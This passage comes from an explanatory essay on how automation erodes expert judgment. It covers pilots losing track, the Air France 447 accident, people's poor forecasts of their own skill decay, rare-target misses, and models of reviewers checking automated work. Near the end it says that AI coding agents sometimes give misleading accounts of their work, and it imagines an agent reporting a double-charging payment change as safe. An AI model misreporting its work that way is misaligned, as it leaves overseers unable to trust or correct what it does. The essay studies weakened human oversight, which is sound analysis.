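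The experiment would need roughly 50 people for each length of break to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 of a standard deviation, the gap between cognitive and physical tasks in the 1998 meta-analysis. This assumes that a person's losses on the two tasks are moderately correlated (r = .5).

Tehranchi and colleagues call for a similar study to test the three-stage theory, with a complex task, several training sessions and longer breaks. They acknowledge that this would be a "significant commitment". The results would still cover only people with a few weeks of training, because researchers can't give a captain with 17,000 flying hours an equal amount of practice at diagnosing faults.

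## How can a skilled operator lose track within minutes?

An operator can lose track of a system after letting a machine handle it for ten minutes, even if her skill is intact. She then has to work out the system's condition from nothing, whereas Bainbridge's operators arrived early and had time to build a picture of it.

In slides from 2000, Endsley divides this out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state. An alarm can signal the failure in a second, but the operator may need much longer to understand what state the system is in.

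### When the route planner stopped working

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people choosing routes for a car journey with varying levels of help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Some people chose without help. For others, the program recommended a route and then left the decision to them, acted only if they agreed, or acted unless they vetoed it. With full automation, the program chose the route while the person watched.

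Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had only watched took longer than those who had been making the decisions themselves. The watchers had also understood less of the situation, although they had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others. People who had shared the decisions with the system fell in between.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the delay was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answer. The experiment was far too short for skill decay to explain it. The delay was the only harm, but it would matter more to a pilot, who may not have time to recover, than to a driver who can pull over and study the map.

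### From supplying information to choosing actions

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They classified automation by what the machine does for the person. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump.

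For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and checked whether people's results followed the same order. A correlation of 1 means that results rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that they fell with every step.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.51 |
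| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |

With more automation, people therefore tended to do better while it worked and worse when it failed, a pattern Onnasch and colleagues compare to a taller tree having further to fall.

The pattern was much stronger in six studies that compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. In these studies, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember a word better if they came up with it themselves.

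This is plausible, but the −.90 figure is unreliable. According to the paper's table, only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown. The ranking method also treated a small but statistically significant effect the same as a huge one. The result is a reason to suspect that handing over decisions is especially harmful, but it is weak evidence of how harmful.

Only three of the 18 experiments tested experts, and most of the others tested students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in reasonably complex work, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

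Awareness can also increase with automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber studied several ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. Onnasch and colleagues calculated that awareness in that study tended to rise with automation (a correlation of about .60). A machine that takes over tedious work may free some of a person's attention, which they can use to understand the situation better.

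### What pilots do with the spare attention

*Thoughts in Flight* looked at how 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots used the attention that automation freed up. They flew a simulated arrival into New York's John F. Kennedy airport and had to cross one waypoint at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots.

The autopilot steered between waypoints throughout. At the higher level of automation, the flight management computer also worked out when to descend and how to meet the height and speed targets. At the lower level, the pilot estimated when to descend and entered each target on a panel. Pilots could switch between the two levels as they normally would.

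An experimenter interrupted each pilot eight times to ask what they were thinking about, collecting 144 answers in all. The table sorts these answers in three ways.

| Situation when the experimenter asked | Answers | Task at hand | Flight more broadly | Unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level of automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher level of automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
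| Missing a height or speed target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Setting the automation | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off the automation | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

With the higher level of automation, pilots spent less time thinking about the immediate task and more about the flight as a whole, as supporters of automation promise. Their minds wandered about equally often at both levels. They wandered more when the flight was going well, and most when nobody was setting the automation.

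This seems to conflict with the later 747 study, in which pilots' minds wandered far more with the autopilot on than when they flew by hand on raw data. But *Thoughts in Flight* didn't include hand-flying, because the autopilot was steering at both levels of automation. The pilots also chose the level themselves, and only 24 answers came from the lower one. A pilot might have chosen the lower level because the arrival was getting complicated, which would also have kept their mind on the task.

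Casner and Schooler think the pilots were fairly disciplined about when they let their minds wander. But pilots can choose those moments only by how the flight appears to be going. The aircraft approaching Amsterdam stayed on the glideslope while it lost speed, so a pilot who glanced at its path would have thought it was a good moment to relax.

A pilot can also lose track by concentrating hard only on getting the automation to work. When pilots were missing a target, half of their answers were about the immediate task. They thought somewhat less about the rest of the flight, though that difference was not statistically significant.

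The study did not test pilots' awareness of their situation, but it describes two earlier navigation experiments by Casner that did. In one, pilots using advanced navigation equipment sometimes did not know where they were. In the other, even a perfunctory conversation about where they were and where they were going reversed the effect. A brief conversation could not have restored a skill that had faded over years, so those pilots had probably just stopped following the flight.

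In another study by Schooler and Casner, reported by UC Santa Barbara, pilots monitoring a flight often missed events because their minds wandered. They reported unrelated thoughts up to 50% of the time. Other tasks, such as talking to air traffic control, also led them to miss events. Evidence from cars is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers' workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

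### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes the aircraft uses to measure airspeed.

The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight control computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilots never lowered it for long enough, and all 228 people on board died.

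| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree again |
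| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilots first lost track of the flight path. While one flew, the other read out failure messages and did not realise that the aircraft was climbing. In the dark, he could not easily see how his colleague was moving the sidestick. Within half a minute he noticed the climb on his instruments and asked his colleague several times to descend. But he did not give a height or nose angle to aim for, and then went back to the failures.

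They also lost track of the flight director. Its command bars disappeared and reappeared several times. Just before the long stall warning, they came back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither copilot mentioned the change. BEA thinks the flying copilot may have followed the bars, believing they would hold the cruising altitude.

The captain is the clearest example of someone out of the loop. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours but had not seen the failure or the climb. When he came back, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, close to its altitude when he left, but it was falling fast. To work out why, he would have had to ask the copilots what had happened, and he had hardly any time to do so.

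The stall warning also stopped around the time he returned, although the stall had got worse. The measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on. When the copilot who was flying later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Anyone relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

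In the minutes before the failure, the copilots had discussed the weather, warned the cabin crew about turbulence, turned slightly left and reduced speed, so they do not fit the usual picture of bored people watching a machine. They lost track after the automation returned control to them, when they had too much to deal with at once.

The crew also failed to diagnose the problem. Both copilots noticed the loss of airspeed information, but neither called for the procedure for unreliable speeds, which includes switching off the flight directors and holding a set nose angle and thrust. BEA reviewed 17 similar events and found that crews rarely called for the procedure and that many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. The copilots had practised with unreliable speeds in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the many failure messages they now faced.

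The crew also never identified the stall. The copilot flying the plane may have thought it was going too fast. He said, "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. The copilots' training had linked shaking to both excessive speed and stalls, but on the A330 shaking happens only near a stall. BEA had to infer what he believed from recordings of his words and actions, so this explanation is uncertain.

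The flying copilot mishandled the aircraft before anyone had much chance to diagnose the problem. Within about ten seconds, he had raised the nose to 11 degrees while moving the sidestick rapidly from side to side, almost as far as it would go. The climb, at up to 7,000 feet per minute, slowed the aircraft. BEA calls his nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive. It attributes the first partly to shock but cannot fully explain why he kept raising the nose. Neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

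The accident is therefore a poor example of pilots losing judgment while keeping their handling skills. Bad handling came first, and BEA concluded that the crew's failure to control the flight path made it impossible for them to understand the situation. The accident is also weak evidence of skill decay. The copilots had experienced stalls only in basic training and one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet, so they may never have learned to recognise one in cruise.

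### From minutes to years

Losing track on every flight could still contribute to skill decay, because a pilot who isn't following the aircraft gets no practice at reconstructing its state. According to *Thoughts in Flight*, pilots' minds wander most when the flight is going well and they have nothing to set, which is the case for much of a long, uneventful flight.

But about half of the pilots' thoughts at those times were still about the wider flight. A pilot who thinks about which approach to expect gets some practice at prediction, even if the map display removes the need to work out the aircraft's position. This habit might therefore protect prediction while another part of judgment fades. The Honeywell pilots' results fit this idea, since prediction seemed to hold up better than collecting and integrating information, but that study did not record what they used to think about in the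 air.

The evidence linking loss of track to loss of skill is mainly correlational, such as the correlation Casner and colleagues found between mind wandering and navigation errors. Loss of skill could instead be the cause, because a pilot whose navigation skill has already faded would find it harder to follow the flight without the computer's help and might give up sooner. To find out, researchers would have to record how closely pilots follow their flights over several years and test their unaided navigation at the beginning and end.

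## Can experts and their employers tell that judgment has faded?

Few experts have their unaided skill tested both before and after they start using automation, so they and their employers usually have to guess how much of it they have lost. If they guessed well, fading judgment would be manageable, because they could arrange practice before anything went wrong.

### Guessing one's own decline

In *(Inaccurate) Beliefs about Skill Decay*, Connolly and colleagues (2024) asked people to forecast how much of a new skill they would lose. According to *When AI Takes Over*, Dinerstein's (2025) article for the American Council on Science and Health, online participants learned to translate Latin, work out what a piece of computer code would output, or trace a line on a screen with a mouse whose directions were reversed. Before repeating the task one, two or three weeks later, they guessed how well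 they would do.

People expected to get worse, but they greatly underestimated how much. The last column of the table shows what the percentages would mean for someone whose score actually fell by 20 points.

| Task | Share of the decline that people foresaw | Expected drop if the real drop were 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Translating Latin | 47% | About 9 points |
| Predicting code output | 41% | About 8 points |
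| Tracing with a reversed mouse | 72% | About 14 points |

People's forecasts were off by about twice as much for the two thinking tasks as for the motor task. They were worst for predicting what code will do, the task closest to an auditor's work. If the same pattern holds for experts, they would be slower to notice a decline in their judgment than in their hands-on skill.

The difference between the motor and thinking tasks may not hold, because the experiments included only one motor task. The percentage of their loss that people foresaw also depends on how much they lost. Someone who expects to drop 10 points on every task will foresee all of a 10-point loss but only half of a 20-point loss. People might therefore seem worse at predicting their decline on the thinking tasks simply because they forgot those tasks faster. Dinerstein's summary doesn't rule this out, because it gives neither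 the size of the declines nor the number of participants.

Neither the length of the break nor people's initial skill reliably changed how wrong they were. Older participants lost more skill over two weeks and were less aware of the loss. This may not apply to senior captains, who have decades of experience, because the participants had only just learned the task.

In a fourth experiment, participants made one forecast right after training and another two weeks later, just before the test. The later forecasts were 42% more accurate but still missed 36% of the decline. People evidently learn something from the passing of time, but less than they would from trying the task.

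In the fifth experiment, outsiders forecast other people's decline, to help explain why performers underestimated their own. The outsiders were far more accurate than the performers, so part of the error seems to be vanity. But they also expected too small a drop, which suggests that people have a poor idea of how skills fade. Performers based their forecasts heavily on their best past score and largely ignored their age, although average score and age both helped predict their actual performance. An expert who judges their diagnostic skill by the hardest fault they ever solved would make a similar mistake.

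### Rusty, but at what?

Childs and colleagues asked newly licensed private pilots to predict how well they would do on their eight-month check flight, and to rate afterwards how well they had done. The predictions had a correlation of .50 with the pilots' overall error rates, and the ratings had a correlation of .69. Both correlations were significantly stronger than at certification, perhaps because nearly everybody had flown well then, so there was less difference between pilots to predict.

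These correlations show that the pilots who flew worst tended to know they were among the worst, but not whether pilots knew how much their skills had declined. The correlation would have been perfect even if every pilot had made exactly twice as many errors as they expected.

The pilots were less accurate at judging particular tasks, such as steep turns or short-field landings, with correlations from −.10 to .69 and an average of .36. The study's conclusion that these judgments "failed to show any relationship" to the pilots' errors is overstated, because an average of .36 is weak but not zero. With roughly 30 pilots, a single correlation has to reach about .36 to be statistically significant, so many of the correlations would have fallen short even if the pilots had some insight. Each task's score also rests on only a few measurements, so it is partly luck, which nobody can predict.

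Even so, a pilot who feels rusty but can't tell which skills have faded will have trouble fixing them. Childs and colleagues worried about this because American private pilots largely decided for themselves what extra training they needed. They hypothesized that more experienced pilots might be better judges of their own skill.

The airline pilots in the 2024 Honeywell study had far more experience, but they showed a similar mixture of general doubt and misplaced confidence. Some of those who had been away longest felt less sure of their flying, yet half of all the pilots were satisfied with a holding pattern they had programmed wrongly. Pilots in regular practice made this mistake too, so it is better evidence of poor checking than of unnoticed decay. Lubold and colleagues suggest training pilots in self-assessment and continually reinforcing their skills.

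### When the results still look good

The private pilots had at least just flown the aircraft when they rated themselves. An expert who always works with an automated aid has no recent unaided work to judge by.

People tend to expect their future performance to match their current performance, even when they have good reason not to. Kornell and Hausman (2017) tested one explanation, that people judge by what they can observe, and they can usually see how well they are doing but not whether their ability is changing. The experiments studied people whose skill was improving with practice, so applying the explanation to declining ability is an extrapolation. An automated aid would probably make decline even harder to notice, because the performance a person observes would be partly the machine's.

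A doctor whose AI system helps to read scans may keep getting good results while their own ability to read them declines, and may take those results as proof that nothing has changed. Macnamara and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?* They base it on earlier research and do not measure skill decline in anyone using an AI system.

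Some evidence suggests that people are less naive than this. In a laboratory experiment by Görgülü (2025), participants knew they would forget things and chose how much effort to put into memorising accordingly. This is compatible with the forecasting experiments, where people also knew they would get worse but misjudged how much. In Görgülü's model, people learn how fast they forget by trying to recall something and seeing whether they succeed, which they seldom have to do when software supplies the answer.

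Cho's 2024 working paper, whose abstract National Affairs reprinted, studied baseball umpires who had worked with robot assistance and then lost it. Accuracy dropped sharply among both highly skilled and inexperienced umpires, and it dropped further among those who had used the robot longer. Umpires who had worked a full season with it had still not regained their initial accuracy by the end of the next season. They also got worse at judging whether a baserunner was safe.

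Other umpires missed a whole season when the COVID-19 pandemic cancelled it, and their performance declined much less. This comparison, which Volz and Dorneich's flight-planning experiment could not make, suggests that working with an aid can be worse for a skill than not working at all. The umpires who worked with the robot may instead have got used to its standard for a correct call, or to concentrating less. Neither is quite the same as losing the skill, though a few days of readjustment can't easily explain a drop that lasts a whole season. An umpire's call is also a split-second perceptual judgment that involves little diagnosis. But the case does show how an aid can conceal a loss, because the size of the umpires' decline became clear only after the robot was gone.

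### Why the employer's figures don't help

To tell whether an expert's judgment has faded, an employer needs some evidence of what the expert can do alone, and the usual performance figures don't contain it. Outsiders were the better forecasters in Connolly's experiments, so an employer with that evidence might notice a decline that the expert misses.

Suppose an automated checker finds a share *a* of the errors in some work, and a human reviewer working alone would find a share *u*. If the two miss errors independently of each other, the share they find together is:

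*a* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when the reviewer's skill halves.

| Checker finds | Reviewer would find alone | Together they find |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 99% |
| 95% | 40% | 97% |
| 85% | 80% | 97% |
| 98.3% | 40% | 99% |

In the second row, the reviewer has lost half their skill, but the combined result has fallen by only two points. The third row gives the same combined result with a fully skilled reviewer and a slightly worse checker, so the employer can't tell from the total which of them has declined. In the last row, an update to the checker has returned the combined result to its starting value despite the reviewer's loss of skill.

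To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 99% to 97%, the employer would need about 770 known errors from before the decline and 770 from after it. To detect the fall from 80% to 40% with the checker switched off, it would need fewer than 25 from each period. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors were missed, which is one reason to test reviewers with planted errors.

In practice, the checker and the reviewer don't miss errors independently. The errors that get past a good checker may well be the hardest to catch, in which case the reviewer adds even less to the total caught, and any decline in their skill is even harder to see. The reviewer's own skill becomes visible when the checker fails, so people may discover a decline just when they are relying on the reviewer.

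Employers and regulators therefore rely on indirect signs, such as how much someone has practised. In 2016, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly manually. This is a serious gap because recent practice is a good predictor of how well pilots fly by hand. Judgment is harder to track than hand-flying, since an aircraft can record when its autopilot is off but not whether the pilot worked out the aircraft's position before looking at the map.

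The American rule on recent experience has the same weakness. It requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, so it counts hands-on work. All eight current pilots in the Honeywell study satisfied the rule, but three got the holding pattern wrong. Lubold and colleagues concluded that time away from flying did not account for all the loss they saw, so the date of a pilot's last flight is an uncertain guide to how much the pilot has lost.

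Total flying hours were no better at predicting how well the private pilots flew. Childs and colleagues found that recent instrument training was the only part of the pilots' backgrounds related to their performance, and they warned that relying on hours or written tests could be "totally misleading". But their pilots all had fairly similar experience, so hours might be more informative in a more varied group.

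The remaining option is to test people directly, but tests can be poor. At the time of the study, American private pilots had to pass a flight review every two years. Childs and colleagues reported that instructors had no guidance on which skills to assess and no objective standard to apply, that they ran the review in different ways, and that nobody documented the failures. The two-year interval was also too long, since pilots without further training showed nearly all of their decline in the first eight months.

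A stricter test could still leave the employer unsure what to do next, because clumsy handling and a lapse in thinking can earn the same mark. For example, a pilot who climbs through an assigned altitude may have forgotten it rather than mishandled the aircraft. An employer who saw only the marks might send the pilot to practise hand-flying when the pilot had actually stopped thinking ahead.

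## Why is checking a machine's work more exposed than taking over from it?

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot can see within seconds how the aircraft responds, and everyone on board notices a bad landing. Someone who approves a machine's faulty work usually sees no sign of the mistake.

Suppose an online shop loses sales because its payment requests to the bank sometimes get no reply. An AI agent changes the software to resend any request that gets no reply within ten seconds. The change passes every test, and the agent reports that it is safe. An engineer then has to decide whether to approve it.

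The change has a serious fault. Sometimes the bank takes the money but its reply goes missing, so the second request charges the customer again. The old software gave each payment one reference number, which let the bank recognise a duplicate, but the new software gives each attempt its own number, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment.

### Four premises

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, makes much the same argument about AI systems as Bainbridge made about process plants: the better the machine, the less prepared its overseer. Applied to audit, the argument needs four premises:

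- Audit consists almost wholly of reconstructing what happened, predicting what will follow, and comparing both with what should happen.
- People lose these abilities when they stop using them.
- Automation takes away their practice.
- A missed error, unlike a bad landing, gives no signal.

The engineer's task fits the description of audit. She has to reconstruct what the bank and the shop each have on record when a reply goes missing, predict what the second request will do, and compare the new numbering with the old. Human reviewers do other useful things too. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that their comments also cover understanding, testing and passing on knowledge, whereas over 95% of AI agents' comments are about improving code or finding defects. An engineer with faded judgment could still teach a junior colleague something, but she would be a poor safeguard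 against the double charge.

Audit needs no hand-eye skill, so the argument requires only that judgment fades, not that it fades faster than handling. Which fades faster matters when comparing audit with taking over, where handling can make up for lost judgment. The Honeywell pilot who could not explain why his aircraft was slowing down switched off the automation and flew by hand. The engineer can similarly refuse a change she doesn't understand and leave the old software running. But first she has to notice that something is wrong, and a reference number that changes between attempts is much less conspicuous than a falling airspeed.

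The evidence that these abilities fade is fairly good for calculation and remembering procedures, weaker for state reconstruction, and weaker still for noticing, since almost all the 747 pilots noticed their broken instruments. None of the studies of pilots included finding a fault in finished work, so it is plausible but untested that these abilities fade in the engineer's case.

How much practice she loses depends on what the shop automates. If the agent writes the code, she no longer has to work out what happens when a reply goes missing, or spend an evening tracing a double charge. She still reads changes, unless an automated checker takes over much of that too. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who have become so removed from the code their agents write that they struggle to find and fix even simple problems.

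The engineer would not hear about the double charge for a long time. It happens only when a reply goes missing after the bank has taken the money, which might be once in several thousand payments. The customer may not notice for a month, and the support staff may refund the money without telling her. But if she wrongly rejects a sound change, whoever asked for it will probably complain the same day. Since the only mistakes she hears about are false alarms, she could learn to object less.

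Some errors are obvious. If a change stopped the shop from taking payments at all, someone would call within minutes. The shop would find that sort of error without an auditor, so it needs her mostly for errors that are hard to notice.

### When the checker has already said yes

Even an engineer in full practice may defer to the machine. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of how people use imperfect decision aids. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, appears when other tasks compete for attention. They found that it also affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Restoring an engineer's lost skill would therefore not solve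 either problem.

Someone who checks a machine's work seems more exposed to automation bias than someone who takes over from it. When an autopilot disconnects, it no longer gives the pilot an answer, although other equipment may. An engineer reviewing a machine's change starts from the machine's answer, because she has to judge that change. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

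They also report that experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automated tests of separate parts. Neither shortcut would catch the double charge, because "send the request again" sounds harmless in the plan and the tests use an imitation bank that never loses a reply. Asking the agent may not help either, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they have done. An agent that keeps asking for permission can also tire people until they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

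### Separating skill from reluctance

An engineer might approve a faulty change because she can't tell it from a sound one, or because she doubts it but is reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates these two causes.

It uses a *hit rate*, here the share of faulty changes that she rejects, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound changes that she rejects. The hit rate alone would be misleading, since someone who rejected everything would score 100%. The two rates combine into a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which is unrelated to the *d* that researchers use for skill loss:

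*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645.

Imagine that every change makes the engineer suspicious to some degree. Her suspicions about sound changes form one bell curve, and her suspicions about faulty changes form another, further to the right. *d′* is the distance between the two peaks. She rejects any change that raises her suspicion past a threshold, and she can move that threshold without getting better or worse at telling sound changes from faulty ones.

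If she finds 50% of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, her *d′* is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To find 90% with the same false-alarm rate, she would need a *d′* of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes would be enough to tell these two levels apart. According to Gan and Gan, its standard error would be about 0.25 at the lower level.

### Errors that hardly ever come

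As AI agents improve, a reviewer meets fewer faulty changes, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications that compared rare targets with common ones. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, raising their threshold for saying "yes" by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. It barely changed their ability to detect the target, as measured by *d′* (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

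Reluctance to object can make a checker miss many more faults even if her skill hasn't changed. Suppose the engineer has the *d′* of 2.926 that lets her find 90% of faulty changes with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If she becomes so reluctant to object that her false-alarm rate drops to 1%, she will find only about 73% of them, which means she will miss nearly three times as many as before.

Any particular kind of error is rarer than errors in general. One code change in 100 might contain a serious fault, but an engineer could review thousands before seeing one that charges customers twice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

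Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who rarely see a target start to answer too quickly, and that they catch many of their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to mind wandering. These explanations are encouraging, because an engineer who approved a change hastily or while distracted could reopen it before release. But other attempts to reduce misses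 have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

The effect is larger when people learn after every answer whether they were right, apparently because the feedback keeps reminding them how rare the targets are. In some tasks the effect disappears without feedback. This complicates the argument about audit, because an engineer who hears nothing after missing an error doesn't learn from it, but she may also not become quite so reluctant to object. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect compared with real work. They also found that small studies reported the largest effects, a possible sign that researchers left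 weaker results unpublished.

Reviewing code is also very different from looking for a tool in a picture. The engineer can look straight at the faulty line and still not see what it would do if a reply went missing. The rarity of faults probably makes her less willing to object, but these experiments don't show by how much.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

A good automated checker can make up for all of these problems while it works. Gan and Gan ask what happens to the human reviewers' skill in the meantime. In their mathematical model, an organisation decides how much to spend on practice and training, knowing that skill fades and that the checker will sometimes fail.

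The model squares *d′*, because the squares of independent sources of evidence can be added together:

total *d′*² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

Basic evidence is what a person without special training can detect, which Gan and Gan set at 0.25. An engineer who finds 50% of faulty changes on her own has a *d′*² of 1.645², or 2.71, of which 2.46 comes from her skill. To find 90%, she needs a *d′*² of 8.56, of which 8.31 must come from her skill. She therefore needs about 3.4 times as much skill to find 1.8 times as many faulty changes.

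The same formula gives the value of extra skill. This table shows the effect of one more unit for an engineer whose skill starts at 2.46 and whose false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

| Automated checker | Errors found with present skill | Errors found with one more unit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 61% | 11 points |
| Weak (supplies 2.25) | 72% | 79% | 7 points |
| Strong (supplies 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

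The extra skill makes almost no difference while the strong checker is running, though it would matter a great deal if the checker failed. The organisation has to pay to maintain that skill all the time, and practice is expensive because people work more slowly than the machine. An organisation that weighs costs against benefits will therefore maintain less skill when it has a better checker.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that had each gone a long time without a failure and differed only in the quality of their checkers. The figures below come from that simulation, which used illustrative settings, and nobody has measured them in a real workplace.

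| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker misses less than 1% of errors until the checker fails, and then misses nearly 80%. People with no special training would miss about 87%, so its reviewers have little advantage left. The gap between the organisations narrows because each starts rebuilding skill as soon as its checker fails, though in practice new training could take longer to work than the simulation assumes.

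None of the three organisations in the simulation is complacent, since they all foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of the errors they miss. The strongest checker is also well worth having on average. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one using the weakest. During failures, however, the first organisation misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%.

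The result gets worse when others bear some of the harm from errors. If an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps so little skill that it finds 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. The shop could be in that position if many customers never notice that they have paid twice.

Requiring that people always be able to find at least half of the errors themselves would change the organisation's choice. In the simulation, this requirement adds about 15% to the combined cost of checking and missed errors with the strongest checker. It adds nothing with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill to meet it.

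How far the model applies depends on some of its assumptions. It assumes that the checkers are unavailable 20% of the time, which would be very poor reliability for a software service. If failures were rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to keep its reviewers in practice. The model also assumes that skill fades by 15% per period unless practice or training replaces it. A period has no fixed length, and Gan and Gan did not fit the rate to field studies of doctors or programmers.

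The model also assumes that people and checkers do much the same job, so that more of one reduces the need for the other. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret. A better tool of this kind could give the organisation a reason to keep more skill. The model also leaves out automation bias and being out of the loop, which affect how well people with a given level of skill perform in practice.

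### An afternoon with the records

Pilots who take over may have seconds to understand what is happening. An auditor often has hours and a full record of what the machine did. The captain of Air France 447 could not pause the flight to find out what he had missed, but the engineer can leave the change unapproved until tomorrow. In Endsley and Kiris's route-planning experiment, the people who had only watched took longer to decide but made no worse decisions, and a delay like that would matter very little to the engineer.

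She can also rerun the work. If she sends a test payment and deletes the bank's reply, she will see two charges without having to predict them. Time and records therefore help her catch up after being out of the loop. They also help with half-forgotten knowledge, because the old code may remind her what the reference number was for. But she still has to know which of the many possible situations to test. An engineer who no longer thinks of lost replies will run a hundred other tests, miss the double charge, and approve the change with more confidence than she had before testing.

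Reviewers also don't always have enough time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce steps and output faster than people can meaningfully review them. If an agent writes 30 changes a day, an engineer who spends a full eight hours reviewing them has 16 minutes for each.

Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay the decision or suspend the service. An organisation can also tell its reviewers to object more readily. In their simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors that the organisation with the strongest checker finds when the checker first fails from 21.5% to 50.6%. But its reviewers then reject 200 of every 1,000 sound changes instead of 50, and someone has to look at all of those again. A hospital that needs the answer today might not have time for that, even if a shop could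 manage it for a week.

### Isn't checking easier than doing?

Checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it, as with a sudoku. If the same is true of payment software, the engineer could lose much of her ability to write it and still be good enough to review it.

This is right when a definite test exists. Once somebody suspects a double charge, a single test payment shows whether it happens. But to approve the change, she has to judge that it contains no serious fault of any kind, and no single test can show that. The hard part of the review is thinking of the lost reply, which she would also have had to do to write the change properly herself.

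There is also a little evidence that AI-written code takes more checking than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when the code was AI-written. The difference is small, and it may only mean that another round is easier with an agent, because it replies at once and the reviewer needn't worry about annoying anyone.

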